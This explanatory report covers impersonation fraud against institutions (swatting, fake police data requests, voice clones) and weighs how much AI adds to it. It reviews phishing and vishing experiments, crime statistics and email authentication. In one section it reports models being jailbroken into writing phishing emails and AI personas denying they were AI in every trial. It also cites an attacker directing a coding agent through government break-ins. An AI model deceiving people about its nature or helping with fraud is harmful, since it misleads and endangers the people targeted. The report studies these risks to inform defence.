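On 28 December 2017, after two players of an online video game quarrelled, Tyler Barriss, a 25-year-old in Los Angeles, phoned city hall in Wichita, Kansas. He falsely said that he had shot his father and was holding other family members at gunpoint. City hall passed the call to emergency dispatchers, who sent police to the address he gave. The address had come from one of the players, who no longer lived there. When Andrew Finch, an unarmed 28-year-old who had no part in the quarrel, came to the front door, an officer shot him dead.

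Nobody confirmed the story before the police arrived, and it is hard to see how anyone could have in a few minutes. A court sentenced Barriss to 20 years in prison, and Wichita agreed in 2023 to pay Finch's family $5 million. Other callers have done this on a much larger scale. Federal prosecutors said Alan Filion, a California teenager, made more than 375 swatting and threat calls between August 2022 and January 2024. He received a four-year sentence.

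### What makes a channel fragile

| Channel | Can the recipient undo the action? | Time pressure | Who bears the loss? | Prior relationship? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police data request | No, once the data has gone | High in emergencies | The subscriber | Often none with a small force |
| Supplier payment | Sometimes, within days | Usually created by the impostor | Usually the payer | Yes |
| Central bank transfer | Sometimes, until the receiving bank pays out | Routine | The account holder, in Bangladesh's case | Yes |
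| Internal payment order (Arup) | Sometimes, within days | Created by the impostor | The company | Yes, as colleagues |
| Password reset | The reset, but not what an intruder does with it | Moderate | The client, unless it recovers money from the help desk | Yes between the companies, rarely with the caller |
| Domain dispute notice | The lock, but not the disclosure | Two business days | The domain owner | Yes |
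| Emergency call | No, if someone is hurt | Minutes | The people in the house | None |

An existing relationship gives the recipient only limited protection. Bangladesh Bank was a customer of the New York Fed, and registrars deal repeatedly with the same few dispute bodies, so the false messages looked routine. A relationship does provide contact details that predate the request, which the recipient can use to check with the real institution. The Fed and name.com could have done this before they acted. A carrier that hears from a tiny police force for the first time must find a reliable number before it can check.

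Institutions also have less reason to spend money on checks when their mistakes harm someone else. Phone companies, registrars and dispatchers can all harm a person who isn't part of the exchange and has no chance to object. But Arup lost its own money, so having something at stake doesn't guarantee adequate checks.

Some institutions could take reversible actions immediately and delay irreversible ones, which are the most dangerous. A registrar could lock a domain at once but withhold the owner's details until it has confirmed the notice. A company could approve an invoice but delay the first payment to a new account. Dispatchers are less able to delay because they have to send someone, but they can tell officers that nobody has confirmed the report.

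Domain disputes should be among the easiest channels to secure, because only a few bodies can send a genuine notice and two business days leave time to verify it by phone. Emergency calls are the hardest, because anyone can make one and a delay may be fatal. Emergency data requests are nearly as hard, because so many police agencies can send them.

Of these incidents, only the Arup fraud clearly involved AI. The hackers in the Bangladesh case and the impostors who wrote to registrars needed only a message in the right format. Help desks and dispatchers often act on a live call, so an AI agent that could hold a convincing phone conversation would threaten them more directly.

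## What can AI agents do in an impersonation, according to experiments?

An impostor has to learn about the target, write a believable message, sometimes speak on the phone, and answer questions if the recipient hesitates. An AI agent might also run many attempts at once. Researchers have tested AI at each of these stages, mostly in studies of *phishing*, which means sending deceptive messages to get people to click a link, hand over information or send money. *Spear phishing* is phishing tailored to one recipient. The systems they tested run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

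These systems did well against students, university staff and members of the public. No published experiment appears to have tested them on the trained reviewers who handle police requests.

### Learning about the target

For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 staff of a German university as part of its security training. Given only a person's email address, their software searched the web for it, read the first five results and used small language models to condense them into a profile. It found public information about 4,010 people (52%).

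The researchers split these people into thirds by profile length, and the third with the longest profiles clicked about half as often as the others. Given longer profiles, the models paraphrased more and kept fewer concrete details in the emails. People with a large public presence may also be warier.

An agent does better if it knows more at the start. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers for their university and field of work, then had an agent look some of them up online. Its profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases, and described the wrong person in 4%. Compiling a similar profile by hand took the researchers about 23 minutes.

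Personal details can also make a message look fake. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 working Americans AI-written emails with four levels of detail, from the name of their workplace to a coworker and a shared project. With each extra level, people rated the emails 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale, and the odds that they said they would click rose by 28%. But details that were wrong, vague or unsuited to email made people suspicious. The participants had supplied the details themselves and knew the emails were fake, so the study shows which details people find plausible but can't predict how many would really click.

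An impostor posing as a sheriff's office also needs information such as an officer's name, the layout of the agency's subpoenas and the right legal code. These studies did not measure how well an agent would gather it.

### Writing the message

In a 2024 study by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of people clicked on AI-written phishing emails. Articles about AI and fraud often contrast this with the study's 12% click rate for human-written emails, but the 12% is not the click rate for emails by skilled human writers.

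In one experiment, researchers divided 101 volunteers at random into four groups of about 25. One group received a spam email taken from the researchers' inboxes and toned down until email programs stopped blocking it, and 12% clicked. Another group received emails written by human experts, and 54% clicked. AI-written emails also got 54%, and AI-written emails that a person could correct got 56%.

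The groups were too small to show that the AI was as good as the experts. In a group of 25, the 95% confidence interval around a rate of 54% runs from about 35% to 72%, so either could have been much better than the other. The difference between the AI and the spam, about 13 people compared with three, is unlikely to be due to chance.

The volunteers were also easy targets. They had signed up through university flyers and mailing lists for a study that promised them targeted marketing emails, so a message from a stranger about their field would not have surprised them. The researchers counted clicks on a link, which is a much smaller step than giving up a password or a customer's address. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same results in a journal, so it adds no new evidence. The model that wrote the emails,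 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dates from 2024.

Czybik and colleagues compared the same kinds of writing on a much larger group and got a different ranking.

| Email | Clicks in Heiding and colleagues (101 volunteers) | Clicks in Czybik and colleagues (7,741 staff) |
|---|---|---|
| Spam or generic phishing | 12% | 4.1% written by people, 3.7% by AI |
| Spear phishing by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Spear phishing by AI, with human corrections | 56% | Not tested |
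| Spear phishing by human experts | 54%, with one email for the whole group | 24.2% |

In the larger study, the human-written emails clearly did better than the AI ones. A senior researcher spent five minutes reading about each of 100 people and two minutes writing to each, and 24 of the 99 who received the email clicked. However, the AI emails came from small open-source models running on a single graphics processor. ChatGPT produced better profiles in a small trial, so current models would probably narrow the gap. The university had also warned its staff a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming.

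The researchers concluded that personalisation almost triples the click rate, but this is probably an overestimate. Everyone who got a personalised email had some public information online, while most people who got a generic one did not. Among staff with public information, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked on generic emails, depending on the group. The advantage of personalised emails is smaller when compared with these rates.

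The university's commercial spam filter flagged only one of the 3,949 emails the researchers tested on it. In the experiment itself, the researchers had exempted their emails from filtering to make sure they were delivered.

Phishing from inside an organisation resembles an account takeover, because the message seems to come from a colleague. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested AI-written and human-written emails of this kind on roughly 9,000 employees of a large public university and found them about equally effective.

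Click rates also vary too much between workplaces to compare across studies. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), 19,341 employees received simulated phishing emails between 2016 and 2020, before any of these models existed, and clicked on 12.5% of them. When an email led to a page that asked for login details, 3% of recipients entered them.

### Speaking

A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024) tested clones of 220 people's voices, made with a commercial service. The study played pairs of short clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both clips had the same speaker. When one clip was a clone of the person in the other, the typical listener said yes 83% of the time. The typical listener said yes to every pair of genuine clips from one speaker, and to 11% of pairs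 from two different people with similar voices.

Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each voice was real. They were right about 61% of the time for clones and 67% for real voices, compared with 50% for guessing. Listeners did better with longer clips, and most clips lasted only a few seconds, so a long phone call might give people a better chance of spotting a clone.

Other studies give a wide range of results. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that people detected clones with 60% to 80% accuracy in most studies. Knowing the speaker does not necessarily help. In one study, participants correctly recognised the cloned voice of a professor they knew in only 37% of cases. *VIPBench* (2026), with 1,290 listeners, gives a score of 0.59, which suggests that clones pass for the person they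 copy less often than Barrington and colleagues found.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) mixed AI and human readings of the same scam scripts, and participants could not reliably tell them apart. The study had only 22 participants.

A reviewer at a phone company has usually never heard the officer's voice, so an impostor doesn't need to imitate it. Voice cloning matters more where the recipient compares voices, as the New York Fed did after the Bangladesh theft.

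### Answering questions

An AI that phones someone also has to handle unexpected questions. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) tested six leading voice models in a survey experiment with 4,100 Americans and interviewed 12 people. The researchers' summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, reports that up to 36% of participants would or might have complied, and that some models did as well as human callers in many of the tests. The caller's persuasiveness was the best predictor of compliance, whether or not people thought they were hearing an AI.

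In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) paid 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company and take three calls from an AI system. In one call, the AI posed as someone with a plausible reason to ask for the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or the secretary's social security number. It got the confidential information it asked for from 124 people (52%). The study had no human callers for comparison, so it can't show whether AI is better or worse than a person at this.

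The researchers told some participants only to be professional, and 77% of them gave up the information. The rate was 33% among participants who were also told that phone fraudsters had already targeted the company and that employees were responsible for protecting its information.

Of the 116 people who did not give up the information, 48 put the caller off, for example by offering to transfer the call to a colleague or asking for the request by email, and the AI hung up. If everyone had followed a rule that the person who answers the phone can't release information alone, this caller would have failed every time. A newer agent might also send the email.

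Longer calls were slightly less likely to succeed, perhaps because people had more time to notice something wrong. But AI can also build trust over days of text messages. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 22 people chatted for a week with two partners, without being told that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also reported trusting the AI more.

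The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so professional fraudsters might have done better. The human and AI partners also recommended different apps, and the participants had agreed to talk to both every day. Still, when the AI forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, participants accepted a simple excuse.

An impostor rarely needs to spend a week befriending a reviewer. But the Revolut fraud went on for several months, and an agent could easily keep up that kind of correspondence.

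Studies of political persuasion have much larger samples. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an August 2025 experiment in which a conversation with one of four chatbots moved people's opinions by 0.203 points on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.135 for a short video of a human advocate. The video was at a disadvantage because it could not respond to objections. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes an earlier study with 900 participants, in which GPT-4 with personal information about the other person had 81% higher odds of persuading them than a human without that information. In tests summarised in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), more capable models persuaded people more often.

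If that trend holds, current models would outperform the ones tested in most of the phishing studies. But survey respondents can change their minds about immigration without consequence, while a reviewer who releases a customer's records has to justify the release with a document.

### Running many attempts at once

The clearest advantage of AI is that it saves time and money. Czybik and colleagues produced 4,010 personalised emails on one graphics processor, at roughly 45 seconds and three cents each, while their human expert took seven minutes per email. Heiding and colleagues needed 34 minutes to research and write one email by hand, while an AI email cost about four cents. They estimated that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. In Figueiredo and colleagues' experiment, AI phone calls cost between $0.50 and $1.16 per success.

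AI agents can now hold thousands of live conversations too. *Researchers used AI phone calls* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI callers discussed politics by phone with 4,300 American adults. Using a male voice made no meaningful difference to how persuasive the callers were.

Easy, repeated attempts help impostors most against the public. A fraudster who emails 4,000 people may need only one of them to respond, and the recipients rarely tell each other about the emails. But a phone company's legal team receives all the requests sent to the company, so a burst of similar fakes could stand out if someone looks at them together. An impostor who spread the requests over many companies would be harder to spot this way.

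### Do the models refuse?

AI companies train their models to refuse to help with fraud, but the models did not refuse reliably in published tests. In 2024, most models declined when Heiding and colleagues asked them outright for a phishing email, but the researchers still obtained the emails they needed, and no model refused to gather information about a target. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested six leading models against four categories of attack. Several models were almost completely susceptible to some of them. The researchers then sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and 11% fell for them.

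Refusing the right requests is difficult because a fraudulent message can be worded exactly like an honest one. An invitation to join a research project is harmful only if the sender is lying about it. The same is true of a police data request, which a real officer might reasonably ask an AI to help draft.

A recipient also cannot count on an AI to identify itself. Gressel and colleagues instructed three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to play a human character, then asked them in several ways whether they were AI. In all 300 trials, the models denied it or stayed in character.

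All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may refuse more often, and some companies report efforts to counter abuse of their services. Neither helps when someone downloads an open model and runs it on their own computer, as Czybik and colleagues did.

### Would this work on a trained reviewer?

The participants in these experiments were students, university employees, older volunteers and paid survey respondents, most of whom had no procedure to follow and little to lose. A legal-response reviewer has a checklist and colleagues to ask, and usually has time to examine an ordinary subpoena. Warnings cut disclosure by more than half in Figueiredo and colleagues' experiment, so reviewers should be harder to fool than the average participant.

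Reviewers are more vulnerable in other ways. A university employee can ignore an unexpected invitation without penalty, but a carrier that ignores a valid subpoena risks a fine. Reviewers also expect demands from strangers, so an impostor doesn't have to explain why he is writing.

Good writing also matters less in a subpoena than in a phishing email, because police documents follow standard forms. Discord and Revolut trusted a genuine official account, which an AI agent can't get by writing a better request.

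An AI agent might gain access to a police email account by deceiving its owner. An officer in a small police force who receives an unexpected email is in much the same position as the university staff in the phishing studies, and a stolen password could open a mailbox that companies trust. The phishing results may therefore be better evidence about the risk of account takeover than about the people who review requests. The phone experiments probably apply best to help desks, whose work resembles the secretary's in the role-play.

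An experiment on reviewers would need their employer's cooperation. Researchers could build a copy of the company's request queue, fill it with invented customers, and mix fake requests with realistic legitimate ones. Human experts would write some of the fakes, and an AI agent would write others and answer the reviewers' emails and calls. They would also vary the sender, from an unofficial address to a real account in a simulated takeover, to separate the effect of AI from that of a trusted domain.

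Researchers would measure how often reviewers accepted fake requests or rejected genuine ones, how long each decision took, and whether reviewers contacted the agency using contact details obtained outside the request. Testing on a copy of the queue would avoid delaying real emergencies, though reviewers who know they are in a test may be more careful than usual.

To tell a 10% false acceptance rate from a 20% rate by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 200 fake requests of each kind, and somewhat more because each reviewer would handle several. That number is manageable. By comparison, AT&T alone processes more than 1,000 legal demands a day.

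Companies may have run such tests privately. The nearest public evidence comes from a role-play by Figueiredo and colleagues and from the university phishing exercises. The "employees" in the role-play had about a minute of video instruction, and the phishing exercises measured clicks by people whose job was something else.

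## Is AI increasing impersonation in the real world?

Impersonation is increasing, at least in the United States, and criminals use AI for some of it. How much of the increase AI has caused is much harder to establish, because most crime statistics cover fraud against individuals, victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI, and nobody publishes a count of fake requests between institutions. The clearest evidence is of criminals using cloned voices to pose as senior officials and as a partner in a law firm.

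### What the FBI counts

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 17,367 complaints about people posing as government officials in 2024 and 32,424 in 2025, when victims lost $798 million. According to the FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026), the centre received nearly 61,000 such complaints between January 2025 and July 2026, with losses of more than $1.6 billion. If the two counts use the same definition, complaints rose from about 2,700 a month in 2025 to about 4,100 a month in the first seven months of 2026.

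These are frauds on individuals, so they don't show whether fake data requests to companies are becoming more common. Typically a stranger phones, accuses the victim of a crime and threatens arrest unless the victim pays. In 6,833 cases the caller claimed that the victim had missed jury duty or a court date. Fraudsters posing as foreign police or diplomats took much more from each victim, about $77,000 on average and over $140 million across 1,809 complaints. Some of them wore fake uniforms and used mock government offices. The FBI mentions AI only as a way to look like an official on a video call.

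The FBI also counts complaints that mention AI. Its annual report for 2025 was the first in 25 years to include a section on AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*.

| Type of complaint, 2025 | All complaints | Mentioning AI | Share | Losses where AI was mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893 million |
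| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632 million |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | 0.8% | $7 million |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | $30 million |

Complaints of government impersonation rose by about 15,000 in 2025, and only 260 of that year's complaints mentioned AI. The true number is surely higher, because victims can't always tell when AI was used. The FBI believes that many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far it was involved. But to explain even half the rise, AI would have had to cause about 7,500 complaints, or 29 times the number that mentioned it. Most of these frauds are threatening phone calls, which people can make without AI.

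Businesses that mentioned AI in a complaint of business email compromise lost about $224,000 on average, compared with $123,000 for all such complaints. Only 135 complaints mentioned AI, so a few large losses could explain the difference. Companies that lose more may also investigate more thoroughly and so be more likely to discover that AI was involved.

### Cloned voices

In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors had been posing as senior US officials since April. They sent text messages and AI-generated voice messages, often to current or former officials and their contacts, to get into personal accounts. According to the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), issued that December, the activity went back to at least 2023, and impostors had posed as White House and Cabinet officials, members of Congress and senior state officials.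 Either the early victims did not report the messages or nobody connected their reports.

Impostors would start with a subject the target knew well and almost immediately suggest moving to an encrypted messaging app. There they might ask for a copy of a passport, a wire transfer or an introduction to someone else. Some asked for an authentication code that let them copy the target's contact list, which would give them names for further attempts.

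Impersonating senior US officials is closer to a fake police request than a jury duty scam is, because officials routinely act on messages from other officials. The impersonation also worked without a government account, since a new phone number is easy to explain. The number of victims is unknown. Vicens (2025), in *Malicious actors use AI to pose as senior US officials, FBI says*, reported that the FBI did not immediately say how many people had received the messages. The FBI gave no figure in December either.

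*Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) reports that in February 2026 scammers cloned the voice of a law firm's managing partner, and a private bank transferred $108 million as a result. That is more than four times what Arup lost in 2024 and over three times the total losses in the AI-related business email compromise complaints that the FBI received in 2025, so a few large frauds can matter more than the number of complaints. In another case, federal prosecutors charged three men over an alleged $129 million scheme to impersonate executives with AI, according to WBAP's *From Fake CEO Calls To Garland Police Briefings* (2026).

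In October 2026 a Florida sheriff said that scammers had cloned the voice of an officer in Osceola County and left a resident a voicemail about an arrest warrant. They also used the officer's photograph. Cole notes similar scams in Georgia and Pennsylvania that month, but the reports from those states did not explicitly mention AI. Some said only that the callers sounded like local officers, which a person could do without AI.

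Cloned or invented voices now also deceive emergency call centres. Diaz (2026) reports in *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers* that swatters increasingly use synthetic voices and sound effects to make convincing false emergency calls. Alan Filion's case showed that one determined person could already do great harm, but a synthetic voice makes it harder for dispatchers to recognise a repeat caller, because it hides the caller's own voice and can sound like a different frightened person each time.

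### What Europol and the companies have seen

Criminals use AI to impersonate bank help desks and police officers, according to Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the EU police agency's annual assessment of internet crime. Fraud call centres also use voice bots to screen large numbers of potential victims, then pass the promising ones to human callers, who still do most of the persuading.

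Europol is less clear about AI agents. It calls them "a developing driver for crime" in its chapter on fraud, but writes in its outlook that criminals have already begun using them to run entire operations with little human involvement. The assessment draws mainly on qualitative information from major investigations in 2025 and does not count AI cases, so it is good evidence that investigators have come across these practices, but not of how common they are.

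AI companies can see some misuse directly by inspecting how people use their models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how state-backed hackers used Google's Gemini model in late 2025. An Iranian group used it to search for organisations' official email addresses, translate messages and, from a target's biography, invent a persona the target might respond to. Another group used it to look for email addresses and account credentials, and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to the same accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector.

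Phishing can give hackers access to official accounts, which they can then use to send fake requests. Still, Google had not seen state hackers gain any "breakthrough capabilities" from AI. It found a tool said to create autonomous agents, but no evidence that anyone had used those capabilities in a real attack. Google can't observe hackers who use a rival's model or run an open one on their own computers.

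Stronger evidence on agents came a few months later. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), from a security company, describes how one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Researchers recovered the attacker's records, in which 1,088 typed instructions led the AI to carry out 5,317 commands. In November 2025, Anthropic had reported a Chinese-linked spying campaign that used the same tool, but outside researchers disputed the account because the company released no technical evidence they could check.

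The Mexican attacker took tax, civil registry and patient records. Check Point does not describe any fake requests, but someone who can break into an agency's computers may also be able to get into its mailboxes without buying an account.

Check Point Research also describes a phishing service for rent that includes AI models. Once a customer has access to a stolen mailbox, the models read thousands of emails, pick out payment amounts and deadlines, and draft a fraudulent payment request in the owner's style. Similar software could also copy the style of genuine requests in a police mailbox, as the hackers who deceived Apple and Meta may have done by hand.

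Check Point concludes that the techniques are old and that AI has changed their speed and scale. It sells security products, so it has a reason to stress the danger. But it found that every operation it described was discovered through the attackers' own mistakes or an AI company's monitoring, not through the victims' defences, so operations without such mistakes may have gone unnoticed.

### What a police account costs

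Criminals can try to buy a genuine police email address to send requests from. In February 2026, a seller on a criminal forum offered US police email accounts for $1,000 each, according to the security company Dataminr's *Cyber Intel Brief* (Miller-Osborn, 2026). The same seller asked $2,000 for an account on Kodex's *request portal*, a website where verified officials submit data requests to companies instead of emailing them.

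Kodex, which tracks this market itself, gives a wide range of prices in *When Criminals Built Businesses Out of Your Data* (2025), partly because an account in a small jurisdiction costs less than one in a big city's police department or a federal agency.

| Offer | Asking price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Government email account | $70–100 | Kodex, 2025 |
| Police email account, from more than 25 countries | $20–1,500 | Kodex, 2025 |
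| Login details with templates for emergency requests | $200–500 | Kodex, 2025 |
| Personal guidance through an attack | $1,000 or more | Kodex, 2025 |
| US police email account | $1,000 | Miller-Osborn, 2026 |
| Forged police identification, as an extra | $500 | Miller-Osborn, 2026 |
| Account on the Kodex portal | $2,000 | Miller-Osborn, 2026 |

These are asking prices on criminal forums, where some sellers presumably take the money and deliver nothing. Kodex also has a commercial interest in the subject. The prices are too few and too varied to show whether accounts are getting cheaper. Even so, a teenager with some savings could afford a genuine account, though the buyer would still need something to send.

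### Do impostors need AI for fake police requests?

Impostors have so far managed without AI. Better writing would have added little in the Charter and Revolut cases, where the recipients trusted the sender's address. Someone who doesn't know how to word an emergency request can buy a template, and the Kodex report describes impostors who researched a Pennsylvania police department's procedures and made convincing paper badges. Impostors can already produce a convincing request, but they lack a genuine account to send it from.

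AI could still make an account more useful to its buyer. Many of the accounts on sale belong to foreign police forces, and an English speaker with a stolen Brazilian account has to write like a Brazilian officer. AI can translate the request and find a suitable legal code, so the FBI's advice to look for codes that don't fit the country will catch fewer fakes. An agent could also answer a reviewer's questions at any hour, and AI callers have done about as well as human ones in many controlled tests. It could prepare requests to dozens of companies in the time a person takes to write one.

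How much this matters depends on what a request costs to send. A simple model divides the price of access over the number of requests an impostor can send before companies block the account or domain, then adds the labour for each request:

cost per request = access price ÷ requests before blocking + labour

The numbers below are illustrative. The $1,000 matches the asking price for a US police account, and the rest are assumptions, including that AI cuts the labour cost from $10 to $1 per request.

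| Route | Access price | Requests before blocking | Cost with $10 of labour | Cost with $1 of labour | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine police account | $1,000 | 50 | $30 | $21 | 30% |
| Lookalike domain | $10 | 5 | $12 | $3 | 75% |

AI saves $9 per request on both routes, but the person with the genuine account still pays $20 per request for access. So AI helps most where an impostor doesn't need a genuine account. The reported uses of AI fit this pattern. Anyone can phone a dispatcher, and the people posing as senior officials needed only a phone and a plausible reason for writing from a new number.

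A request is worth more if the recipient is likely to believe it. Suppose companies accept eight in ten requests from genuine accounts but only one in ten from lookalike domains. Without AI, each successful request costs $37.50 through an account and $120 through a domain. With AI, the costs fall to about $26 and $30, so a criminal who would once have bought an account might now settle for a cheap domain.

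The model is sensitive to the price of accounts. If an account costs $100, which Kodex found to be the top of the range for ordinary government email, and is used 50 times, access costs only $2 per request. AI then cuts the total cost per request from $12 to $3, as it does for a lookalike domain. If companies block the account after five requests, access costs $20 per request again. That $18 increase is twice what the impostor saves by using AI, so companies that spot a stolen account quickly and warn each other could more than cancel the effect of cheaper labour.

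AI might also make the accounts cheaper. An agent that can send phishing emails to thousands of officers, or break into an agency's network, could put many more accounts up for sale. If the price of a US police account fell from $1,000 to $100 and labour cost $1 per request, a request would cost $3 instead of $30, with most of the saving coming from the cheaper account. The Mexican break-ins make an AI-driven fall in prices more plausible than it looked a year ago, although no public evidence yet links AI to the police accounts on sale.

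The model leaves out the risk of arrest, which Nicholas Weaver thought was the main deterrent to criminals. AI does not remove that risk, and an impostor who sends more requests leaves more evidence. But an impostor who can work from abroad in fluent English may have less to fear from American police.

### More fakes for the same reviewers

Suppose a company's check misses 10% of fake requests. It lets through one fake if ten arrive and 50 if 500 arrive, even though its error rate is the same.

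The company might not notice the extra fakes. Another 500 fake requests would have added only 1.4% to Verizon's 35,001 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, or fewer than three a day. Reviewers would be strained only if thousands of fakes arrived. They would then have less time for each request and would probably miss a larger share. If they missed 20%, 100 of the 500 fakes would succeed.

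A person's risk depends more on how many times impostors try to get their data than on the total number of fake requests. A stalker looking for someone's address needs only one company to release it. If ten companies hold the address and each has a 10% chance of accepting a fake request, the chance that at least one does is 65%, assuming their decisions are independent. An agent would make it easy to send all ten requests and answer reviewers' questions, which is tedious to do by hand.

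A stricter check would stop more fake emergency requests but also delay more genuine ones. Suppose Verizon adopted a check that caught 90% of fakes and wrongly held up 1% of genuine requests, or about 350 over six months. If ten fakes arrived in that time, it would stop nine, and many people would call that a bad trade. If 500 arrived, it would stop 450 with the same number of delays. How strict the check should be therefore depends on how many fakes there are, which companies find hard to measure. A company that set its rules when fakes were rare could keep them long after fakes had become common.

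Low-effort fakes often come from addresses with no history. In 2025, someone posing as an officer in Mercer Island, Washington, signed up for the Kodex portal the same day the fake police domain was created. A program can flag a domain that new before a reviewer reads the request, however well AI has written it.

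## Do email checks and police request portals stop impostors?

Mail servers check where a message came from, so clever wording does not help it pass. These checks can stop an impostor who forges a police address, but not one who writes from a lookalike domain or a stolen police account, as most known impostors did. Stronger logins at police forces would make accounts harder to steal. Request portals let a company check the officer as well as the address, but impostors have got into those too.

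### What a mail server checks

Every email has two sender addresses. Mail servers use the *envelope address* to handle delivery, and the reader sees the other. The two can differ for innocent reasons such as forwarding. Kitterman (2014), in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*, explains that email's original protocols let a sending computer give any domain as its own. Three later standards make such forgeries detectable.

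Suppose a phone company receives a message that seems to come from a sheriff's office that uses all three. The company's mail server works through these steps:

1. *SPF (Sender Policy Framework).* The sheriff's office publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. The phone company's server looks up the list for the domain in the envelope address and checks that the message came from a server on it.
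2. *DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail).* The sheriff's server adds a digital signature to each outgoing message, computed from the text and some of the headers, including the visible sender address. The phone company's server fetches the public key from the signing domain's public records and checks the signature.
3. *DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance).* The phone company's server compares the domain in the visible address with the domains that passed the first two checks. The message passes if at least one of them belongs to the same organisation.
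4. If the message fails, the server looks up the policy that the sheriff's office has published for failures. The policy can be "none" (no preference), "quarantine" (treat the message as suspicious) or "reject".

The third step is needed because anyone can pass the first two for a domain they own. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the current version of the standard, points out that even a bad actor can publish an SPF list or sign messages.

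A pass shows that the domain's owner authorised the message to use the domain. It covers only the part of the address after the @ sign, so it does not show who at the sheriff's office wrote the message or whether that person has a case to investigate.

### Three impostors

| Sender | SPF | DKIM | DMARC | What the reviewer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged sheriff's address | Fails, or passes only for the impostor's own domain | No valid signature from the sheriff's domain | Fails | Depends on the sheriff's policy: nothing, a message in the spam folder, or a normal message |
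| Lookalike domain | Passes | Passes | Passes | A normal message from the wrong domain |
| Stolen sheriff's account | Passes | Passes | Passes | A normal message from the right domain |

The forged message fails the email checks because the impostor's server is not on the sheriff's list and cannot produce the sheriff's signature. The police force sets the policy that largely determines what happens next, and the phone company cannot change it. If the policy is "none", the forgery can reach the inbox like any other message.

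Many domain owners leave their policy at "none". Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026), in *From Matrix to Metrics*, scanned 100,000 of the most popular domains every day from April to December 2025. At the start, only about 26% had settings that told recipients to send every forged message to spam or refuse it. Over the eight months, 89% of all the domains did not change their settings.

US government bodies do better. According to Valimail's *2026 State of DMARC Report* (2026), about half of their domains enforce a strict DMARC policy, but nearly 22% have no valid DMARC record. Valimail sells DMARC services, but the records are public, so anyone can repeat the count.

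DMARC use rises when someone with the power to require it does so. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that use among US federal civilian agencies rose from about 14% to over 91% within eighteen months of a 2017 directive that required it. The directive does not bind state or local police. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft now require DMARC from anyone who sends them 5,000 or more emails a day, but a small police force probably sends far fewer, and senders can comply with a policy of "none".

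A strict policy can also block genuine messages. If a county forwards an officer's email through another server, that server may not be on the list, and SPF fails. Herr and Levine therefore tell recipients not to reject a message just because the sender's policy is "reject", but to treat it as suspicious if they know nothing else about it. A company that takes emergency requests by email therefore has good reason to check its spam folder, where forgeries also end up.

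Forging an address also fails to get an impostor the data if the company sends the records to the official address, as Apple does, since they go to the real police force. This may be why none of the known police impostors clearly relied on a forged address. The method would better suit an impostor who needs no reply, such as one who wants a bank to freeze an account.

A lookalike domain passes every email check because the impostor owns it. Herr and Levine say that DMARC does not address visually similar domain names. Kodex has found impostors setting up SPF on their fake domains, so passing every check doesn't show that a sender is honest. In 2025 it found a fake domain for the police in Clifton, New Jersey, that ended in .com, while the real one ends in .org. A fake domain for Great Falls, Montana, had "pd" where the real one has "mt", which arguably made the fake look more like a police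 department's.

A .gov domain would confirm that an American police force's email address is genuine, because CISA verifies the identity of everyone who applies for one, as its *Migrate to the .Gov Domain* explains. CyberOhio's *Challenges for Local Governments* (2026) reports that many local governments put off the move because they would have to transfer user accounts and old mail, pay for licences, and risk interrupting a system they need every day. Ohio set aside over $330,000 to help with such moves, or about $5,700 for each local government that applied in 2024.

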